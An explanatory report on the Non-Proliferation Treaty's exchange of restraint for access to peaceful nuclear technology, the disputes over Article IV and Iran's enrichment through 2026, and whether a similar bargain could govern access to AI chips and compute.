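# The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of restraint for access, and whether it could work for AI compute

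## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty is and what AI compute is

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It lets five of them, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, keep nuclear weapons. The rest have promised not to make or acquire any. The treaty also affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the other parties to help them use it. Many diplomats and scholars read these two halves as an exchange of restraint for access.

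Some writers on artificial intelligence now propose a similar exchange, in which states would accept limits on dangerous AI development and in return could buy advanced chips. The chips would give them compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most compute comes from specialized chips in data centres.

### How the treaty came about

President Eisenhower proposed trading nuclear technology for restraint in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, before the treaty existed. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and her co-author summarize the offer in a blog series on its lessons for AI: countries would get peaceful nuclear technology and expertise if they accepted international oversight and limits on weapons development. The motive was only partly generosity. The programme also reinforced American technological leadership and helped contain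 Soviet influence.

The speech helped bring about the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The agency helps countries use nuclear science for electricity and other purposes. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) lists radiation therapy for cancer and the sterilization of insect pests among the uses the agency supports. The IAEA also applies safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

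Meanwhile, nuclear technology was spreading faster than the checks on it. By the early 1960s many countries were planning or building plants that could make bomb fuel, and trade under Atoms for Peace sped up their work, as Carl Robichaud recounts in a history of non-proliferation for the magazine Asterisk. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study by his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, who expected eight new nuclear powers by 1973, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany.

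That prospect worried Moscow as much as Washington. Negotiations began in earnest in Geneva in 1965. According to Goodman, who spent thirty years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, the two rivals co-chaired the negotiating committee, and together they drafted the text and decided how to answer other countries' amendments. The committee's mandate was narrow. Christopher Ford, an American lawyer and official, points out in *Misinterpreting the NPT* (2011) that the UN General Assembly had asked for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, had left disarmament for later and had not mentioned peaceful uses. Negotiators added both subjects to the text during the bargaining.

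Governments began signing the treaty on 1 July 1968, in London, Moscow and Washington. It took effect on 5 March 1970, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

### What the parties promised

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has eleven short articles, six of which matter most here. The full text is in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

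Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state, defined as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, promises not to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them to anyone, and not to assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. The article does not limit the nuclear-weapon state's own arsenal. Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them. Both promises also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so they apply even if a state says its device is for a peaceful purpose such as digging canals. People took such uses seriously in the 1960s, and Article V was meant to give non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at low cost, without their ever holding the device.

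Article III provides for verification, which is needed because the same technology can serve peaceful and military purposes. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, to a low level for reactor fuel or a high level for weapons. Safeguards therefore track the nuclear material itself. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude an agreement with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The treaty does not require this of the nuclear-weapon states. The article's second paragraph forbids every party to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. This clause ties access to inspection more directly than any other in the treaty.

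Under a basic safeguards agreement, inspectors work from a state's own declaration of its materials and facilities, which left a large gap in the checking for its first two decades. In the 1990s, Robichaud writes in Asterisk, the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary set of stricter rules that gives inspectors more information and access. Robichaud counts 140 states that have accepted it.

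Article IV covers access to peaceful nuclear technology. Its first paragraph affirms the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they comply with Articles I and II. In the second paragraph, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Governments have argued ever since about how much this requires suppliers to provide.

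Article VI commits every party, whether or not it has nuclear weapons, to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline beyond "an early date" and specifies no number of warheads.

Article X lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party itself decides whether they have, but it must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and state what the events are. North Korea has used this provision. Iran's parliament put withdrawal on its agenda in October 2026, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*, though Iran was still a party at the time.

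### The treaty since 1970

Membership grew slowly. France and China stayed out at first, although the treaty would have let them keep their weapons. So did several states with active weapons programmes, such as India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. By Robichaud's figures, the treaty grew from 46 members to 91 by 1975, and it has since become nearly universal.

The treaty had an initial term of twenty-five years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. They extended it indefinitely on 11 May 1995. Since then, the non-nuclear-weapon states have had no renewal vote to bargain with, and their main chance to complain together is the review conference, held about every five years.

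The treaty's last three review conferences ended without an agreed final document, the most recent on 22 May 2026. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that disagreement over Iran defeated the last attempt at consensus. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talk about disarmament. A failed conference does not change the treaty's legal obligations. The next conference is due in 2031.

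### "Three pillars" and "grand bargain"

Neither of these phrases occurs in the treaty. Both are readings of it, and people who know the text well reject them.

UN officials routinely describe the treaty as having three pillars: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful uses. In 2011 Ford said that American diplomats invented this wording in the 1980s to draw attention away from disarmament. In *The Structure and Future of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Ford, 2018), when he was a senior State Department official, he instead called it an accident of scheduling, because the United States had proposed in 1984 that the next review conference work in three committees, and by 1995 delegates were calling the committees' subjects pillars. In both accounts, the phrase came after the treaty. The lecture notes of Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) add that the three-pillar description obscures a conflict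 among the negotiators, some of whom feared the spread of weapons to new countries while others feared the superpowers' arms race.

People use "grand bargain" for two different trades. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, an online course from EU Non-Proliferation eLearning, uses it to mean that the non-nuclear-weapon states give up the bomb and the nuclear-weapon states pursue disarmament. Goodman uses "bargain" to mean trading restraint for peaceful technology. The proposals about AI chips copy this second trade, which this report calls the "exchange" from here on.

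Commentators disagree about how central the exchange is to the treaty. The legal scholar Dan Joyner argued in a 2011 book, and again on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), that the treaty's three pillars are equally part of its purpose and that American officials had wrongly put non-proliferation first. One of his reasons is that the treaty would not exist without Articles IV and VI. Ford concedes that this might be true but denies that it proves much, because negotiators often add a clause to placate the losing side, and such a clause can be essential to a deal without being its purpose. He also notes that the non-proliferation articles are precise and mandatory while the others are vague, and that the drafters repeatedly refused amendments that would have made the others equally firm.

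Ford has the better case on the treaty's wording, but the wording does not explain why some 186 states agreed to be bound. In *Rebutting False Disarmament Narratives in Support of NPT Diplomacy*, published on his website, the New Paradigms Forum, Ford disputes the idea that states traded restraint for disarmament. He argues that non-proliferation benefits every party's security in its own right. A state that gives up the bomb gains if its neighbours give it up too. If that was the main reason for joining, access to technology was an extra, and a compute agreement that offered only access would copy the less important part of the treaty.

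### What compute is

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets their values by processing a batch of data, comparing the model's output with the desired output, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the finished model. Training and inference both consist almost entirely of simple arithmetic, and an AI chip is a processor that does many of these calculations in parallel. AI chips developed from graphics processors, which researchers began using for AI training around 2010.

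The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (the letters stand for "floating-point operation"). A chip has a speed in FLOP per second, and a training run has a size in total FLOP. The two are related simply:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

A footnote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for training GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. Training took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The H100, a chip from the American firm Nvidia, has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second, of which a large run might achieve 30 per cent. At that rate, one H100 would need more than 2,000 years to train GPT-4, and 10,000 would need about 78 days. At the footnote's price of $5.60 per chip-hour, the training would cost roughly $105 million.

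The same arithmetic helps estimate the cost of reaching a compute threshold, an amount of training compute or a size of chip cluster above which some rule applies. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Sastry and colleagues say that this much compute would cost "no less than $100 million", a very cautious minimum, since their own inputs give more than $500 million. Prices have changed since early 2024, but the order of magnitude explains why thresholds appeal to regulators, since a rule at that level affects a few large companies and no university laboratory.

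Chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same capacity. Inference is harder to measure with these counts, because serving millions of users takes many chips, but a single copy of a model can run on comparatively few, and copying the weights takes almost no effort.

### Who makes the chips

The supply of AI chips depends on a few firms. Nvidia designs most of them but does not manufacture them. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors above 90 per cent. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips generally, and Samsung of South Korea had the rest. TSMC relies on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which took decades and billions of dollars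 to develop and which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Most users of AI chips rent time on them from a handful of cloud companies.

These market figures date from early 2024 or before, and the shares may have shifted since. Nuclear equipment production is still much less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues cite between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. The United States already takes advantage of the concentration in AI compute through export controls on advanced chips.

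Sastry and colleagues compare AI compute to uranium. Uranium ore becomes yellowcake, which an enrichment plant turns into reactor fuel or bomb material. Similarly, raw materials become chips, which a developer uses to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Every step in both processes is slow and expensive, and an inspector could in principle watch it. They add that the match is loose. A chip does the processing, so it resembles a centrifuge (the machine that enriches uranium) more than uranium. It also emits no radiation for a border guard to detect.

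### Five conditions for an exchange

An exchange of restraint for access, whether over reactors or chips, needs five things.

1. Something dangerous that the parties can name. The treaty has an easy case in the nuclear explosive device. Hatz and her co-author see no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent in AI.

2. Something valuable that someone can withhold. A supplier who cannot refuse has nothing to trade, and a buyer who can soon make the good at home has little reason to pay for it with restraint.

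3. A way to check. Those who sell must be able to learn whether the buyer is keeping its promise, at a cost in secrecy and intrusion that the buyer will accept.

4. A reason for each side to keep the deal after the first delivery. The restrained must go on preferring access, or the security that comes from their neighbours' restraint, to whatever they gave up. The suppliers must go on supplying when a rival or a domestic industry would rather they stopped.

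5. An agreed list of who is restrained. The NPT's drafters wrote theirs with a date, 1 January 1967, which sorted every state in the world into one of two classes. In a compute agreement the corresponding classes would be restrained parties, which forgo some class of AI development in return for access, and recognized powers, which may carry on with it.

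## What Article IV promises

The access half of the exchange rests on two paragraphs of the treaty, fewer than 150 words in all. Their meaning is disputed, and the dispute matters to anyone who wants to copy the exchange because it concerns what the non-nuclear-weapon states received in return for their promise.

### The wording

Under Article IV's first paragraph, nothing in the treaty affects the parties' "inalienable right" to nuclear energy. Lawyers call this a savings clause because it preserves a right that already exists. Goodman accordingly treats the right as part of a state's broader sovereign right to use natural resources, which the treaty neither grants nor enlarges. The word "inalienable" suggests something stronger. It comes from declarations of human rights and ordinarily describes a right that its holder cannot lose or give away, as Pandey (2026) points out in *Will the 2026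 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right’*. But philosophers have disputed whether even life and liberty are inalienable in that sense, since a state may justly imprison people. The word therefore cannot determine how far a right to nuclear energy extends.

The right covers "peaceful purposes", which the treaty does not define. Articles I and II prohibit only explosive devices, which leaves a middle category of non-explosive military uses. *What's Intent Got to Do with It?* (Jonas and Braunstein, 2018) gives two examples: fuel for submarine reactors, and depleted uranium in tank armour and shells. The United States has long taken "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive" rather than "non-military", a reading that would include both. Jonas and Braunstein want the United States to stop counting them as peaceful. The definition matters in practice because Brazil planned to use its enrichment plant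 for both power reactors and military submarines, according to *The NPT Review Process and Strengthening the Treaty* (Franceschini, 2012).

The words "without discrimination" give all parties the same rights to nuclear energy, although the treaty divides them into two classes for weapons. Some non-nuclear-weapon states call the suppliers' restrictions "nuclear apartheid". They can cite "without discrimination" whenever someone proposes that only the countries that already make nuclear fuel should keep making it.

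States must also exercise the right "in conformity with Articles I and II", so a state that is building a weapon loses the article's protection. This condition omits Article III, on safeguards, which leaves a gap because a state might break its safeguards agreement without anyone proving that it wants a bomb. The United States closes the gap by interpretation. *NPT Article IV* (Ford, 2005), a US government statement to that year's review conference, treats compliance with safeguards as a further condition. *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Sokolski, 2010) notes that the parties named all three articles in the final statement of their 2000 review conference. Article III also limits safeguards, however, by requiring them to comply with Article IV and avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development.

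Besides "the fullest possible exchange", the second paragraph requires parties "in a position to do so" to help further develop peaceful applications, with particular regard for poorer countries. It specifies no technology, quantity or recipient. Ford argues that the word "possible" implies that cooperation may have limits. The drafting history supports him. Goodman writes that negotiators rejected amendments that included rights to fuel technology and duties to supply fuel. The United States also told the other delegations that the undertaking would not override its export laws or compel any supplier to sell.

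### Liberty, assistance and fuel

A state could claim three things under Article IV: the freedom to run reactors and laboratories without obstruction, assistance from countries that have the technology, and the right to every stage of fuel production. Those stages include enrichment and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

The liberty has the firmest basis, though it protects a state less than the word "inalienable" implies. The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on Iraq, North Korea and Iran after the IAEA found them in breach of their safeguards. The Council's power to do so comes from the UN Charter, which is older than the treaty, and Goodman sees nothing in Article IV that reduces that power.

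The claim to assistance is weaker. The parties as a group have a real obligation to assist, but no buyer can demand a particular reactor from a particular seller. In practice, suppliers have been fairly generous. The IAEA's annual spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. Goodman estimates that the increase is about 50 per cent more than rising prices, population and membership would explain. Nuclear power spread from six countries to more than thirty over the same period. A compute agreement in the same words would leave each chip exporter free to refuse any particular buyer, so buyers would have to rely on exporters' usual practice.

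The claim to fuel production has caused most of the trouble.

### The argument that enrichment is included

The broad reading runs as follows.

1. The first paragraph covers "research, production and use of nuclear energy" and excludes no technology. Making fuel is part of producing energy.
2. The only limits it states are Articles I and II, which prohibit explosive devices and help in making them. An enrichment plant is not an explosive device.
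3. The drafters knew that enrichment could serve weapons, and they chose not to forbid it.

It follows that a party may enrich uranium as long as it accepts inspection and is not seeking a weapon.

Good evidence supports the third premise. William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate that neither enrichment nor stockpiling material for a peaceful programme would in itself violate Article II, so long as both were under safeguards. The physicist James Acton found this little-known passage of the testimony and published it in *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008). American negotiators had given other governments the same interpretation. Goodman considers such statements authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the text together.

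Dan Joyner holds that peaceful use ranks equally with non-proliferation among the treaty's purposes, which would strengthen the case. If he is right, an interpreter cannot resolve an unclear phrase just by asking which reading does more to stop the spread of weapons.

Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna goes further in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), claiming an inalienable right to "a full national nuclear fuel cycle" and calling any measure that hampers it a material breach of the treaty. The non-aligned states, which make up more than half the parties, are more careful. In a working paper that Pandey quotes, they assert each party's sovereign right to set its own fuel policy in accordance with its "rights and obligations under the Treaty". This wording leaves room for conditions, which Iran's claim almost entirely rules out.

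Opponents reply that permitting a state to do something does not entitle it to receive the means to do it. They also dispute what the drafters' silence on enrichment and reprocessing shows. According to Jonas and Braunstein, negotiators deliberately kept those words out of Article IV because the nuclear-weapon states did not want to recognize a right to them, and because vague language let both sides claim victory at home. If so, the omission is weak evidence that the parties agreed either to grant such a right or to deny it.

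### The argument that it is qualified or excluded

Supporters of the narrow reading start from the treaty's purpose. In a 1979 report quoted by Franceschini, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter wrote that the treaty is "against proliferation, not for nuclear development". Supporters conclude that an unclear clause should be read in favor of preventing proliferation. This argument persuades only those who already rank non-proliferation above nuclear development, and Franceschini describes it as a minority position among the parties.

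A stronger argument is that the right must be exercised "in conformity with" Article I, which forbids the nuclear-weapon states to assist others towards a weapon "in any way". Robert Zarate, whose work Jonas and Braunstein cite, concludes that the right therefore excludes both explosives and any other technology that could help a state make them. An enrichment plant could help, but so could a research reactor or a physics degree, so a test that strict would leave little of the right. The lawyer Eldon Greenberg proposes a more workable test, which would presume a weapons purpose if an activity carries great proliferation risk, has no reasonable civilian justification and cannot be safeguarded with certainty. An ordinary power reactor would usually pass, but an enrichment plant in a country with one reactor might not.

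Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, argues that an activity counts as peaceful only if inspectors could detect its diversion early enough for others to stop a bomb. Fuel-making fails this test, he says, because each year the IAEA cannot account for many bombs' worth of material, even at plants that states have declared. Defenders of the broad reading can answer that the treaty obliges states to accept safeguards but sets no standard of timely warning, and that Foster mentioned enrichment by name. Sokolski replies that officials in the 1970s only hoped such plants could be safeguarded, and that unexplained shortfalls of material in Japan and Britain have since undermined that hope. His argument is a good reason to change the rule, but it is weaker evidence of what governments agreed to in 1968.

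Sokolski also cites a precedent for changing the rule without amending the treaty. No state ever applied for the peaceful nuclear explosions promised in Article V. Cleaning up the radioactive debris would have cost more than using conventional explosives, and after India's "peaceful" test of 1974 governments came to see any nuclear explosion as a breach of an unwritten norm. Sokolski thinks a right to unprofitable enrichment could lapse in the same way. One weakness of the comparison is that nobody wanted what Article V offered, whereas commercial enrichment plants supply much of the world's reactor fleet and several governments insist on their right to build more. Sokolski himself counts Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, South Africa, Brazil and the United States among the countries that accept the broad reading.

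Official American statements do not quite fit that description. In 2005 Ford called the treaty "silent" on whether a compliant state may develop the full fuel cycle. The only right he denied was a right to receive the technology. Judging by the drafting record, this is close to the best reading of the text. The treaty permits safeguarded enrichment for peaceful purposes but does not oblige anyone to sell the means to do it.

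### Why intent matters

The same centrifuges make reactor fuel and bomb material, and much of the work is common to both. About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. If a plant kept all seven and removed only other atoms, it would have to remove about 809 to reach 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for reactor fuel. It would have to remove 988 to reach 60 per cent and 992 to reach the 90 per cent that a weapon needs. A real plant loses some uranium-235, and the atom count is only a rough guide to effort, but it shows why a stock at 60 per cent alarms people.

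Equipment alone does not show whether a program is civilian or military, so the negotiators judged compliance by purpose. Under what became known as the Foster criteria, facts indicating that a state aimed to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. Such facts would include building a prototype bomb or making parts that have no other use. Safeguards would help allay suspicion but would not settle whether a breach had occurred. Writing on Arms Control Wonk, Acton doubts that anyone can determine intent in practice.

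Governments infer a nuclear programme's purpose from outward signs. Ford's list includes undeclared facilities, purchases through front companies, repeated safeguards violations that look deliberate, and a programme that makes far more sense for weapons than for electricity. Interpreting each sign takes judgment, and rival governments tend to reach different conclusions.

Intentions can also change after a plant is running. A state that can enrich uranium has latency, the ability to make a weapon quickly without having made one. Yudin (2010) explains in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that safeguards check whether a state has diverted material, and that a state openly accumulating material under inspection is not diverting it. Its neighbours may respond by building standby capabilities of their own. A compute agreement that permitted powerful chips only for peaceful training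 would also have to rely on judgments about purpose.

### Iran

Iran signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature and ratified it in February 1970. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had been conducting undeclared nuclear activities, and the agency's board later found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. The United States concluded that the secret programme was meant to produce weapons, which Iran denies. Franceschini reports that when critics pointed to Iran's purchases on the nuclear black market, Iran answered that suppliers had driven it there by refusing to share technology as Article IV required.

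A 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent. After the United States withdrew, Iran raised enrichment to 60 per cent, which Pandey describes as both a protest and a negotiating tactic. The IAEA estimated in 2025 that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent.

The treaty sets no maximum enrichment level, so on the broad reading Iran's enrichment to 60 per cent is not a breach in itself. It is evidence of purpose, though, because civilian programmes have little need for such material. Iran's position is weakest on inspection. Even on the generous reading in Foster's testimony, the treaty protects only safeguarded enrichment. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several sites, according to the Persian text of a later IAEA report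 in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*. Iran's claim to protection is therefore doubtful on either reading, so the case cannot be used to choose between them.

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Nothing in Article IV authorizes force against a state that breaks its conditions. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. The strikes also ended most inspection. The IAEA withdrew its staff for safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September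 2025, but Iran declared them void in November.

Israel and the United States jointly attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, starting a second and larger war. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but their sixty-day deadline for a final agreement passed on 17 August, and a month later the fate of the talks was unclear, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). In September the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, from the pro-Hezbollah outlet Al-Ahed News, reports that 23 members voted in favour and that Russia, China and Niger voted against.

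In a report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, though this does not prove that it has, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and in the latest quarter they saw only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. They have never entered an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

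Iran was still a party to the treaty in late November 2026. In March, lawmakers had submitted a bill to leave the treaty and seek new nuclear partnerships with friendly countries, as Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) reports. Another bill followed the September referral. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss withdrawal, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The foreign ministry said on 23 November that it had not been told of any decision to leave, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*. The chairman of parliament's security committee said that members would urgently pass a bill once the leadership decided to leave, as Vesti.bg's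 *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* reports.

In Mehr News' *Iran not to drop its conditions under pressure, threats*, the foreign ministry's spokesman still gives the right to peaceful nuclear energy as one reason for belonging to the NPT. The lawmakers' complaint is mostly about security. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes a post by a spokesman for the security committee, who wrote, "The NPT has brought us no benefit," and explained that it had not protected Iran from attack. Article IV never offered such protection, but a government deciding whether to stay restrained may give its absence more weight than any shipment of equipment.

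### Supplying fuel without the technology

Suppliers have tried to provide the benefit without the risk by selling fuel while discouraging new enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed guaranteeing reactor fuel at reasonable cost to states that renounced both activities. Under his proposal, only countries that already had full-scale plants could receive more of the technology. By Ford's count, over 170 parties had already decided that they did not need the technology, so for most parties the offer meant giving up an option they were not using.

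Even so, Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Argentina and Iran were among those that refused, according to Sokolski. Some governments suspected that the proposal was an attempt to take away a right. Ford insisted that compliant states would face no discrimination, but the proposal would have preserved the division between countries that make fuel and countries that buy it.

A less demanding option is a fuel bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium that a country can draw on if its normal supplier cuts it off. The IAEA has kept one in Kazakhstan since 2019. Yudin, writing when such banks were still mostly proposals, noted that they would address only the fear of a cut-off. A government may also want enrichment for profit, for prestige or for latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly if it chose to. Canada and Australia, for instance, export uranium and could earn more by enriching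 it first. A fuel bank also would not satisfy the many non-aligned states that, according to Franceschini, care less about the technology than about recognition of their rights and dignified treatment by the industrialized countries.

Yudin prefers multinational plants, in which several governments share ownership, control and profits. Partners would watch one another, which would make cheating harder, and no country could decide alone to use the plant for weapons. In his full version, every state, including the nuclear-weapon states, would carry out sensitive fuel work only under multilateral control. This would meet the complaint about discrimination, but it would require the most change from the countries with the largest national industries, which have the least need to agree. Narrower versions are still being proposed, and Goodman mentions one from 2025, for a Persian Gulf consortium,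 as a possible way to settle cases like Iran's.

The United States has also written the restriction into bilateral agreements, which American law requires before major nuclear exports. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory. Few other buyers have accepted such a clause. A seller can insist on it only while the buyer lacks a good alternative, and the number of suppliers has grown. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, expanded from seven states in 1978 to 46 by 2012.

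The United States also weakened its own negotiating position in 2005, when it began negotiating civilian nuclear cooperation with India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. Sokolski writes that Pakistan, Israel and North Korea then asked for similar treatment. The exception made it harder for the United States to tell treaty members that access depended on further restraint.

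### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties disputed all of this when they met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna wanted the conference to declare that concerns about proliferation "shall not, in any way, restrict" the development of any peaceful nuclear technology. In its working paper, Iran cited the final documents of earlier conferences as proof that the right extends to enrichment and reprocessing. The non-aligned states pressed their claim to set their own fuel policies and have long objected to export controls they consider politically motivated.

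Goodman, writing shortly before the meeting, expected further difficulties. Iran would probably argue that the attacks on its facilities violated its rights under the treaty. Russia had blocked consensus at the previous conference over a text that criticized its seizure of Ukrainian nuclear plants. The United States had been trying to remove references to climate change and the UN's development goals from IAEA resolutions. His advice was to stop debating rights, because only the treaty's own wording on them could win consensus.

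The chair came close to following it. According to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, but the parties still did not reach consensus. The 2010 action plan therefore contains the last language on the subject that all parties accepted. In it they agreed to respect each country's choices on nuclear energy without jeopardizing its fuel-cycle policies, but they did not say whether a supplier may make a sale conditional on changing those policies.

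## Whether access to nuclear technology bought restraint

Proposals to trade AI chips for restraint assume that a similar trade worked for nuclear technology. Far fewer states built the bomb than governments feared in the 1960s, and many of those that held back received peaceful nuclear technology. But many of them also had powerful allies, feared sanctions or had never wanted a bomb, so the technology may have had little to do with their restraint.

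### The forecasts and the outcome

Most predictions made between 1949 and 1964 treated the further spread of nuclear weapons as inevitable, according to a survey Robichaud cites in Asterisk. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, observed in 1960 that every country able to make a bomb had so far done so.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six warheads, then dismantled them. Of the eight countries on McNamara's 1963 list, China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually built weapons, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not. The list omitted Pakistan and North Korea, which also built them. After India's test in 1974, the CIA named ten more countries with the means and the motive, but only three countries have acquired weapons since. About two dozen others have some latent ability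 to build them.

The treaty's own record looks better still. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and only North Korea has withdrawn. But the record may not last. The Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* warns that countries besides Iran are likely to move closer to a weapon as technical barriers erode and governments reconsider the value of nuclear deterrence.

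The gap between forecast and outcome does not measure what the treaty achieved. The forecasters based their predictions on which countries could build a bomb, so they would have been wrong even without a treaty if many of those countries had no use for one. Robichaud thinks most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of having the bomb and decided against it. He credits security guarantees, export controls and inspections, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing norm against acquiring the weapon, but he does not list civilian assistance.

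### Whether assistance raised the risk

The first large statistical study of civilian nuclear assistance found evidence against the exchange. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined agreements in which one country promises another nuclear technology, materials or training for peaceful use. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, even when the help seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. The paper's proposed explanation is that trained engineers and working facilities make a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed, so a government needs less provocation to begin one.

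Four scholars responded the following year in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), an exchange in the journal *International Security* to which Fuhrmann also contributed. One of the four, Matthew Kroenig, had linked the spread of weapons more narrowly to "sensitive" assistance in his own research, meaning enrichment or reprocessing technology or bomb designs. Fuhrmann's 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, separated the agreements by type and still found a higher risk from those covering nuclear energy.

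Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, objects that an agreement is a poor measure of a nuclear energy programme. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Causation may also run in reverse, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to collect agreements.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the IAEA's own assistance in a 2014 article, which Miller lists among the studies linking aid to proliferation. This is a closer test of the treaty's exchange because the agency gives aid as a benefit of peaceful membership rather than as a favour to an ally. They counted each country's projects from 1972 and tested whether the number of projects related to reactors and fuel predicted an active weapons programme the following year, through 2000. They controlled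 for industrial capacity, military disputes, rivals with nuclear weapons and other likely causes.

Brown and Kaplow found that countries with more IAEA projects were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. For an otherwise average country, going from 0.7 projects to 4.1 raised the estimated probability of a weapons programme from 0.14 per cent to 0.75 per cent. For a country resembling Iran in 2000, the same increase added 12 percentage points. Once they took the IAEA projects into account, agreements between countries no longer had a clear effect. Fuhrmann had found one, although his data start much earlier than theirs.

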